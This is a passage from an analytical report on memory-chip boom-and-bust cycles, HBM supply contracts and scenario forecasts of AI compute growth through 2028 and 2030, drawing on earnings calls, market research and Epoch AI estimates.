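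Three months later, Micron's DRAM revenue had fallen 23% in a quarter, with shipments down about 10% and prices down by a low-teens percentage. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2022 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022) reports that purchases were well below what final users were consuming. Consumer use had weakened, and Micron forecast that PC sales would fall by a mid-teens percentage in 2022 and phone sales by a high single-digit one. Cloud use was still healthy, but cloud companies also cut their purchases because their stocks were high. Micron's own inventory reached 139 days, and AllMind's *MU Q4 2022 Earnings Call* (2022) records that Micron expected more than 150, against a target of 100 to 110.

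In the usual memory cycle, high prices lead makers to expand, and the new supply arrives after buyers have built up stocks. Prices then collapse, and makers cut output and investment, which leads to the next shortage. SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won in 2023, according to TechRadar's opinion article on AI infrastructure. Micron cut its planned spending on chipmaking equipment by nearly half for fiscal 2023, so the industry had less new capacity on the way when AI demand took off.

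Outside the memory market, lead times gave an earlier warning. Microchip, which makes chips for cars and industrial machines, had cut its lead times from 52 weeks to 26 by mid-2023, according to MarketBeat's *Microchip Technology Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Customers were already postponing orders, but Microchip's inventory had fallen by only two days, and the company forecast roughly level sales.

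Two quarters later, Microchip's sales fell 22% in three months, to $1.76 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Microchip Technology Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. By the end of 2024 they were down to $1.03 billion a quarter, less than half their level before the drop. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Microchip forecasts dour quarterly results as customers reduce excess inventory* quotes the chief executive as saying the correction was still not over. Final use can hardly have fallen that far, so a good part of the earlier sales must have gone into customers' inventories.

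### The H100 shortage, 2023–2024

The shortage of Nvidia's H100 accelerators ended because supply grew. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main limit until early 2025. TSMC relieved it by expanding its CoWoS lines. Demand did not collapse when accelerators became easier to get. Nvidia's revenue rose from $61 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2024 to $130 billion the following year.

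Most of the demand therefore seems to have been real, but the evidence is weaker than in the other cases. Nvidia doesn't publish the requests it turned away or the orders customers withdrew, so order inflation could have been large without showing up in its published figures, because fast growth in real need would have absorbed the excess. Sales also don't prove that buyers used the chips, and Nadella's remark about chips that Microsoft could not plug in came after the H100 shortage had eased.

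Two indicators would have misled an observer. H100 rental prices fell to around $2 an hour by 2025, the figure Erdil uses, while purchases of accelerators kept rising. Nvidia's inventory doubled in the year to January 2026, but its sales did not slump.

### What happened to long-term agreements

Suppliers in these downturns rarely enforced their agreements in full. They usually renegotiated.

As the buyer, Cisco had set aside $329 million for purchase commitments that it settled by July 2001. Its accounts imply that it paid about $200 million, or 61% of that amount. DRAM suppliers began switching from quarterly to monthly contract negotiations in late 2018, which let prices fall faster. TrendForce's *Q1 DRAM Contract Prices Witness Sharpest Decline Since 2011* (2019) reports that most PC memory contracts were monthly by March, when the quarterly price decline was close to 30%.

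Before the next downturn, annual volume agreements covered over 75% of Micron's revenue, up from about 10% five years earlier, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q1 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Revenue still fell sharply within a year. More than half of the 23% fall in DRAM revenue came from lower prices, so even enforcing the agreed volumes perfectly would have prevented less than half of it.

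The best-documented case is GlobalFoundries, which makes chips to other companies' designs. It had agreements worth about $27.5 billion with 40 customers, according to Insider Monkey's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Inc. (NASDAQ:GFS) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. By the third quarter of 2023, some customers had asked to change their agreements, and AllMind's *GFS Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) records about $23 million of revenue from these changes. Quarterly revenue was about $230 million lower than a year earlier, so the payments offset roughly a tenth of the decline, though not all of the lost sales were under contract.

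GlobalFoundries offered customers a longer contract or a modest fee instead of the agreed deliveries, according to Insider Monkey (2023). Its chief executive, Thomas Caulfield, said the company wanted to avoid prolonging the surplus. Forcing customers to take chips they can't use only delays their next order. Microchip kept its prepaid agreements, most of them for five years, but was also willing to extend them for customers with weak demand. Its finance chief said it was "not looking to penalize customers", Insider Monkey reports.

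### Whether contracts have ended the memory cycle

The contracts of 2026 are much firmer. Fortune (2026) describes Micron's as five-year take-or-pay agreements, backed in June by $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit. The cash equalled about 18% of the roughly $100 billion in contracted revenue that TrendForce reports for that month. The maximum price is close to the market price of spring 2026. The minimum price should give Micron a higher gross margin than the low 60s per cent it earned in its best quarter of any earlier cycle.

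These terms protect only the memory they cover, which in June was about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume, according to tbreak. Suppose market prices fall by 42%, as Gartner forecast for 2019, and Micron's sales volume stays the same.

| Share of volume that keeps its full price | Fall in DRAM revenue |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 75% | 11% |

The actual falls would be larger, because the minimum prices are below today's. SK hynix's agreements cover a larger share of its capacity, but their prices follow the market within a range.

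Contracts also don't remove a surplus. If a buyer's need falls 10%, from 100 units to 90, and it has to take 50 under contract, its other purchases drop 20%, from 50 to 40. Firm contracts could therefore make the price of uncontracted memory swing more than before.

Memory makers have said before that their industry's boom-and-bust cycle was over. In December 2018, Micron called the industry "structurally stronger" and said its higher margins were structural. Its gross margin, then 59%, fell to 50% in the next quarter. Micron forecast 37–40% for the quarter after that, while still describing the industry as structurally stronger.

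The makers' contracts suggest that they still take the risk of a downturn seriously. In February 2026, while prices were climbing, they preferred short deals that follow the market over long agreements, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Reportedly Shift to Short-Term, Post-Settlement Deals* (2026). By June, Micron had accepted a maximum price in return for a minimum, which it would have had less reason to do if it were sure that scarcity would last until 2030.

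Outside analysts are divided. Vellante thinks a lasting change in the economics of memory and an ordinary cyclical boom are happening together. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* predicted that long-term agreements would not last if they returned, because customers always want lower prices. In The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis said that gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters if cloud companies cut their spending. That would be far steeper than in 2018–2019, when Micron's margin was heading for a fall of about 20 percentage points over two quarters. Minimum prices make such a steep fall less likely for a company with many firm contracts, but Handy's argument about the source of the risk is sound, since the 2018 slump also began with cloud companies.

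Judging by this record, the new contracts will probably soften the next downturn for the memory makers that hold them and shift some of the losses to their customers, but they are unlikely to end the cycle. If prices fell far below the contract minimums for a year or more, buyers and sellers would most likely renegotiate again, though the deposits would give memory makers a stronger position than GlobalFoundries had.

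### Which indicators gave warning

SEMI's index turned first, but it is imprecise. Measures of how easily buyers could get supply gave a clearer warning, one or two quarters ahead. Once deliveries become reliable, buyers have less reason to order extra or hold large stocks, so their purchases can fall while final use is still growing. This is why growth in final use gave no warning in 2018.

| Indicator | Performance | Where |
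|---|---|---|
| Sales growth minus inventory growth | Early, by about a year, but imprecise | DRAM, 2017 |
| Suppliers fill a rising share of orders | Early, by one or two quarters | DRAM, 2018 |
| Price rises slow down | Early, by one or two quarters | DRAM, 2018 |
| Lead times shorten | Early, by about two quarters | Microchip, 2023 |
| A few buyers start to cut their stocks | Early, by about three months | Micron's customers, 2022 |
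| Buyers' inventory grows faster than use | Early by less than two months at Cisco, late for DRAM | Cisco, 2001; data centres, 2019 |
| Suppliers' inventory rises | Late | Micron, 2019 and 2022; Microchip, 2023 |
| Contracts become shorter | Late | DRAM, 2018–2019 |
| Large order book or contract coverage | No warning | Cisco, 2000; Micron, 2021 |
| Strong final use | No warning | DRAM, 2018; cloud companies, 2022 |
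| Inventory rises in dollars | False alarm | Nvidia, 2025 |
| Rental prices fall | False alarm | H100s, 2024–2025 |

Two of the early indicators are available for late 2026, and neither is close to its mid-2018 level. SK hynix's statement about requests implies it can fill less than half of them, compared with over 80% then. Forecasters expect memory prices to rise 17–20% a quarter, compared with 1–2% then. However, the price increases are slowing, and the requests may include duplicates.

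### How far the cases apply to HBM

Four cases are too few to establish that an indicator is reliable. Even an indicator that was right in all four could, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true success rate of only 47%, and most of those in the table have been tested only once. The cases are also famous because something dramatic happened. The table omits periods when lead times shortened and nothing followed, so it probably understates false alarms. The cases also aren't fully independent, since the 2022 glut helped cause the shortage that came after it.

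HBM in 2026 differs from the earlier products in ways that partly offset each other. HBM buyers have paid deposits, whereas Cisco's customers could cancel almost for free, so there should be fewer sudden cancellations. But four designers buy most of the supply, and a change of plan by one of them could have the same effect as thousands of small cancellations in 2001. That change might also come without the gradual easing that gave warning in 2018.

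Makers build HBM for particular accelerators, which discourages buyers from keeping spare stacks but makes any surplus hard to sell. Cisco also had trouble selling its surplus parts. By July 2001 it had sold only $89 million of the stock it wrote off and used another $49 million. By contrast, data-centre operators with extra DRAM in 2019 installed it later. The closest equivalent for HBM would be finished accelerators sitting uninstalled at cloud companies, which would not appear in the inventories of the memory makers or Nvidia.

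Nvidia buys scarce parts and sells finished equipment, so it is closer to Cisco's position than to a memory maker's. Unlike Cisco's, its inventory has stayed level relative to sales. But its purchase commitments roughly quadrupled relative to cost of sales in a year, partly because contracts became longer and prices rose. If AI spending fell suddenly, Nvidia's surplus would therefore be mainly memory it had promised to buy, which would not be visible from inventory alone.

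## Forecasting AI compute under a memory limit

HBM output limits how many accelerators companies can build in a year. AI compute is the total of all installed accelerators, including those from earlier years. A memory shortage slows the growth of that total but does not reduce it.

Suppose that without a memory shortage, the stock of AI compute would triple in a year, from 100 units to 300. If a shortage cuts the 200 added units by 20%, the industry adds 160 and finishes with 260, or 2.6 times the starting stock. At that rate, tripling takes 13.8 months (log 3 ÷ log 2.6 = 1.15 years), about two months longer than without the shortage.

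The effect of a three-year shortfall depends on how it develops. Memory makers might miss the original plan by 20% every year while output keeps tripling. Or growth might slow, so that the stock increases by a factor of only 2.6 each year.

| | No shortfall | 20% below plan every year | Growth of 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 300 | 260 | 260 |
| End of year 2 | 900 | 740 | 676 |
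| End of year 3 | 2,700 | 2,180 | 1,758 |
| Delay in reaching 2,700 | | 2.4 months | 5.4 months |

When output stays 20% below plan, the delay levels off at about 2.4 months. When growth slows, the delay lengthens by almost two months a year, and by the third year additions are 40% below the original plan. HBM looks more like the slower-growth case because, on the earlier estimates, its output in gigabytes grew by almost 90% in 2026 and will grow by about 50% in 2027.

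### Measured growth in compute and bandwidth

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Between 12 and 16 million of these were running, depending on how long installation takes. Epoch AI's earlier figure for the total sold was more than 15 million, so the uncertainty in the stock of compute is about as large as the effect of a serious shortage.

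In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a total memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, growing 4.1-fold a year. It multiplied each chip's quarterly shipments by its bandwidth. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI had to estimate the mix from six public data points. When it repeated the calculation with different versions of the same chips, it got 68 to 75 million TB/s and 4.0- to 4.5-fold annual growth.

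| Epoch AI's measure | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 3.3 times a year | From 2022 to late 2025 |
| Total compute | 3 times | 2025 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4.1 times a year | From 2022 to late 2025 |
| Compute added each quarter | 2.5 times a year | Since 2024 |
| Total 8-bit compute | 2.6 times | Year to November 2026 |

The newer figures are lower, partly because the earlier ones include the 2023 surge, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July, when the last quarter in that data ended.

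If the stock tripled to 20 million H100 equivalents in 2025, the industry added about 13 million that year. If it adds 2.5 times as many in 2026, or about 33 million, the stock would reach 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. This is close to the 2.6 that Epoch AI measured in November.

Total memory bandwidth probably can't have grown 4.1 times in 2026, because there wasn't enough memory. The GB300, Nvidia's main accelerator before Rubin, has 288 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth. If all 4.7 billion gigabytes of the year's HBM had gone into GB300s, total bandwidth would have grown 2.9 times. The older GB200 has more bandwidth per gigabyte, but even if all the memory had gone into GB200s, total bandwidth would have grown only 3.9 times.

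Demand for serving seems to be growing much faster than either measure. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could have generated at the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It estimates 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens and 500 million for requests of 128,000. Epoch AI put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, so demand could already have exceeded capacity if requests were long. The demand figures are weak evidence because they rely on company token totals that mix large and small models, and on the assumption that software engineers everywhere use AI as heavily as those at Meta or Apple.

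### Inputs for three scenarios

A forecast for 2027 and 2028 has to convert requests for memory into chips that run. The three scenarios below use this rule:

memory in new running chips = min(HBM output, requests × share that is real, what buyers can pay for and power)

A request is real here if the buyer would install the memory and run it within the year. All three scenarios use the same starting figures:

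- HBM output is 6.9 billion gigabytes in 2027, the earlier best estimate, and 9.0 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure assumes 12% more DRAM wafers and a rise in HBM's share of them from 30% to 35%. Engadget reports that some expect almost 40% by 2029.
- Requests are twice output in both years, which applies SK hynix's statement to the whole industry.
- Rubin, or chips equally good per gigabyte, takes 30% of the memory in 2027 and 60% in 2028. Rubin has the same memory capacity as a GB300, but 2.4 times the bandwidth and about 3.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic.
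- The stock at the end of 2026 is 100, of which the industry added 62.5 during the year. This follows from the growth in compute above, and the scenarios assume the same for bandwidth.

In all three scenarios, packaging and logic keep up, and designers put enough memory in each package to use the year's memory output. Arithmetic is a proxy for training capacity, and bandwidth is a proxy for serving capacity. For example, if all of 2027's memory goes into chips that are running, arithmetic per gigabyte rises by a factor of 1.75 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3.5). Training capacity then grows by 62.5 × (6.9 ÷ 4.7) × 1.75, or about 161.

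**Memory limits AI compute, and most orders are genuine.** In this case, buyers request twice as much memory as makers produce. Three quarters of those requests reflect real need, so real need is 1.5 times output. Makers sell everything they produce, and half of the requested memory ends up in running chips.

**Some orders disappear.** In 2027, 55% of orders are real, still enough to use all the memory. In 2028 the share falls to 40%, as buyers cancel duplicates and use up their reserves. Buyers then need 7.2 billion gigabytes, leaving 1.8 billion unsold or in storage.

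**Power, buildings or finance run short before memory.** In this scenario, three quarters of requests are real, but buyers can't pay for or power all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. If that rate continues and spending on AI chips grows 30% in 2027 and 10% in 2028, the computing capacity added in 2027 will be 1.9 times the amount added the year before (1.3 × 1.49), and the capacity added in 2028 will be 1.6 times the amount added in 2027. Those chips would use about 75% of the HBM made in 2027 and 66% in 2028.

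### Results for training and serving

| Scenario | Requested memory that becomes running chips, 2027 and 2028 | Training, end of 2027 | Training, end of 2028 | Serving, end of 2027 | Serving, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory binds, orders are real | 50%, 50% | 260 | 560 | 230 | 450 |
| Part of the orders disappears | 50%, 40% | 260 | 500 | 230 | 410 |
| Power, buildings or finance bind | 38%, 33% | 220 | 420 | 200 | 340 |

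If additions kept growing 2.5 times a year, the stock would reach about 260 at the end of 2027 and 650 at the end of 2028. When memory is the limit, training capacity keeps up with this trend for a year but ends 2028 about two months behind it, while serving capacity ends 2028 almost five months behind. Serving falls further behind because Rubin improves arithmetic per gigabyte more than bandwidth per gigabyte.

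The serving figures apply best to long answers and long conversations. In Epoch AI's model, software processes new prompts while the chip waits for data from memory, so services with short requests can become limited by arithmetic speed instead of memory. Their capacity would then grow more like training capacity.

When buyers request twice as much HBM as is produced, half of the requests can be false before any memory goes unused. If the real share of requests falls to 40% in 2028, AI compute ends the year only about 10% lower than if memory had remained the limit. The same change would be a disaster for memory makers, because a fifth of their HBM would have no immediate use, and a much smaller surplus caused the DRAM slump of 2019. Whether orders are real therefore matters more for memory prices than for AI compute, at least over two years.

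Training capacity depends more on how quickly Rubin replaces older chips than on HBM output. The forecast for training capacity at the end of 2027 is 260. It falls to 240 if HBM output that year is 6 billion gigabytes, and rises to 290 if output is 8 billion. If Rubin and equivalent chips take only 10% of the memory, capacity falls to 215, and if they take 50% it rises to 306. The reported delay to large Rubin shipments could therefore reduce compute more than an HBM shortfall would.

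Funding could limit the growth of AI compute about as soon as memory does. 董 reports that SK hynix, on its October earnings call, cited forecasts that cloud companies' capital spending will grow more than 60% in 2027. If performance per dollar improves at its usual rate, that spending would pay for 2.4 times as much new computing power as was added in 2026, while the memory supply would allow 2.6 times as much. Performance per dollar may improve more slowly than usual, because HBM prices are set to double.

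SK hynix also cited a forecast that secured power capacity will grow more than 100%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the power available for new chips doubles, compute additions can grow by a factor of 2.8 before power limits them. But secured power is a kind of reservation, and some of it will arrive late. If available power grows only 40%, the limit falls to a factor of about 2, close to the 1.9 in the third scenario.

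Buildings are harder to add at short notice. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, so many of the biggest sites for 2028 must already be under construction. A power or building limit would also affect HBM sales differently from a financial one. Buyers who run out of money stop ordering, but those whose sites are late may still take delivery, so HBM sales could stay strong while chips sit unused for lack of electricity.

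### Scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It identified packaging and HBM as the limits on chip production at the time, but expected power to limit the growth of training runs first and chip manufacturing second. It estimated that a single training run in 2030 could use 100 million H100 equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

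The scenarios are compatible with that estimate. If the stock was 53 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, it reaches about 300 million by the end of 2028 if memory is the limit, and about 220 million if finance or power is. Epoch AI assumed that one company could gather 10–40% of the available chips, which would give it 30 to 120 million in the first case and 22 to 90 million in the second, with two years still to go. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, also found continued growth feasible, and named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might slow.

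### Why forecasters disagree

SK hynix expects the longest shortage. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). On supply, the company argues that new plants take years and advanced processes are getting harder, so adding factories doesn't increase memory output proportionally. On demand, it cites a forecast that the market for AI data-centre infrastructure will grow about 40% a year to 2030. It also argues that AI already makes money, citing 30–80% growth in cloud revenue and order backlogs two to five times as large as before, as reported by Korea JoongAng Daily. Backlogs are weaker evidence than revenue because they too are reservations, and some come from AI labs that depend on outside funding.

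Epoch AI forecast a memory bottleneck through 2027 because all three makers had effectively sold out. It expected advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) also predicts a tight market through 2027. IDC thinks AI has ended memory's old cycle, but says that makers are deliberately restraining supply. If so, part of the shortage could end sooner than new factories could end it.

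TrendForce has become more pessimistic about prices. In June it expected undersupply to last beyond the middle of 2028, but in late November it forecast that DRAM contract prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in early 2028 (late 2027 in its bear case), according to Thomas in *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028*. Nine days before that forecast, Micron's chief executive had repeated that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

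TrendForce's reasons are mostly about demand. Chinese cloud companies are cutting orders for server memory, although North American ones have replaced most of that demand. High prices have reduced sales of consumer electronics, and political opposition to data centres is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* adds that Nvidia may reduce its funding of smaller cloud companies and that new memory plants open by 2028. The forecast covers ordinary DRAM contracts, so HBM could stay scarce for longer, but cheaper DRAM would probably help its supply too.

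Other forecasts give different dates for a downturn in the memory market. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, with a possible market pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). Some investors worry that oversupply could come in 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

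Jim Handy, the analyst who warned that memory makers' margins could fall to near zero, thinks the shortage is real but temporary. He told The Korea Times that makers based today's output on demand forecasts from two years ago that turned out too low. He thinks AI demand isn't growing fast enough to justify the spending of companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, which put roughly 40% of revenue into capital investment. He expects memory prices to collapse when these companies cut back, eventually to 2024 levels.

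These forecasters mostly agree that supply can't grow much faster in 2027. They disagree about whether AI spending will keep growing at least as fast as memory supply after that. In the scenarios, HBM output grows about 30% in 2028, so the 40% growth in infrastructure that SK hynix forecasts would prolong the shortage if memory use grew at the same rate. Flat spending would probably end it. Epoch AI's memory forecast stops at 2027, and Epoch AI says there is no guarantee that AI spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026.

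Whether memory stays scarce in 2028 also depends on how far real need exceeds output in 2027. If real need is 10% above output in 2027, it has to grow about 19% in 2028 to keep memory scarce. If it is 50% above, it could fall by 13% and memory would still be short. SK hynix's forecast therefore requires less growth in need if most of its customers' requests are genuine.

The case for scarcity in 2027 is still strong. For 2028, TrendForce's forecast deserves more weight than the memory makers' forecasts, because TrendForce sells no memory and changed its view in response to new evidence while prices were still rising.

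### Who gets the compute

Contracts protect the buyers who sign them and concentrate the shortage on everyone else. Suppose makers can supply 100 units of memory and buyers really need 150. If half of that need is under contract, the buyers with contracts get all 75 units they need. The other buyers also need 75 but get only the remaining 25, a third of what they need. IDC likewise sees a widening gap between companies that have secured supply and those that haven't.

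A memory limit mostly favors companies that already own a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies can pay deposits, sign five-year contracts and finance their own sites. Smaller cloud companies that need loans to buy accelerators are in a weaker position, even if they have customers waiting.

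The company that owns an accelerator may not be the one using it. OpenAI used perhaps 10–15% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, mostly in data centres owned by others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. Renting lets compute go to the highest bidder even after the memory is installed. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. GPU rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

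A memory limit would make the leading labs' share of compute grow faster. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 of 100 units of compute and quadruple their use every year, as Epoch AI expected them to do in 2026. After two years they use 320 units. If memory limits the total to 560, everyone else has 240, three times their original 80. If finance or power limits the total to 420, everyone else has only 100.

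Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. The labs probably would not grow that fast for two more years, because investors would have to fund it. If investors stopped, the labs would lose their advantage in bidding for compute just as the shortage eased.

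Users experience the shortage as higher prices and tighter usage limits. Anthropic has lowered its limits during busy hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Epoch AI expects the largest models to be used increasingly for work that justifies a high price, such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Those users may still get better answers than they do now, because small models are improving quickly. Long agent tasks are more vulnerable to the shortage because they need the most memory bandwidth per token.
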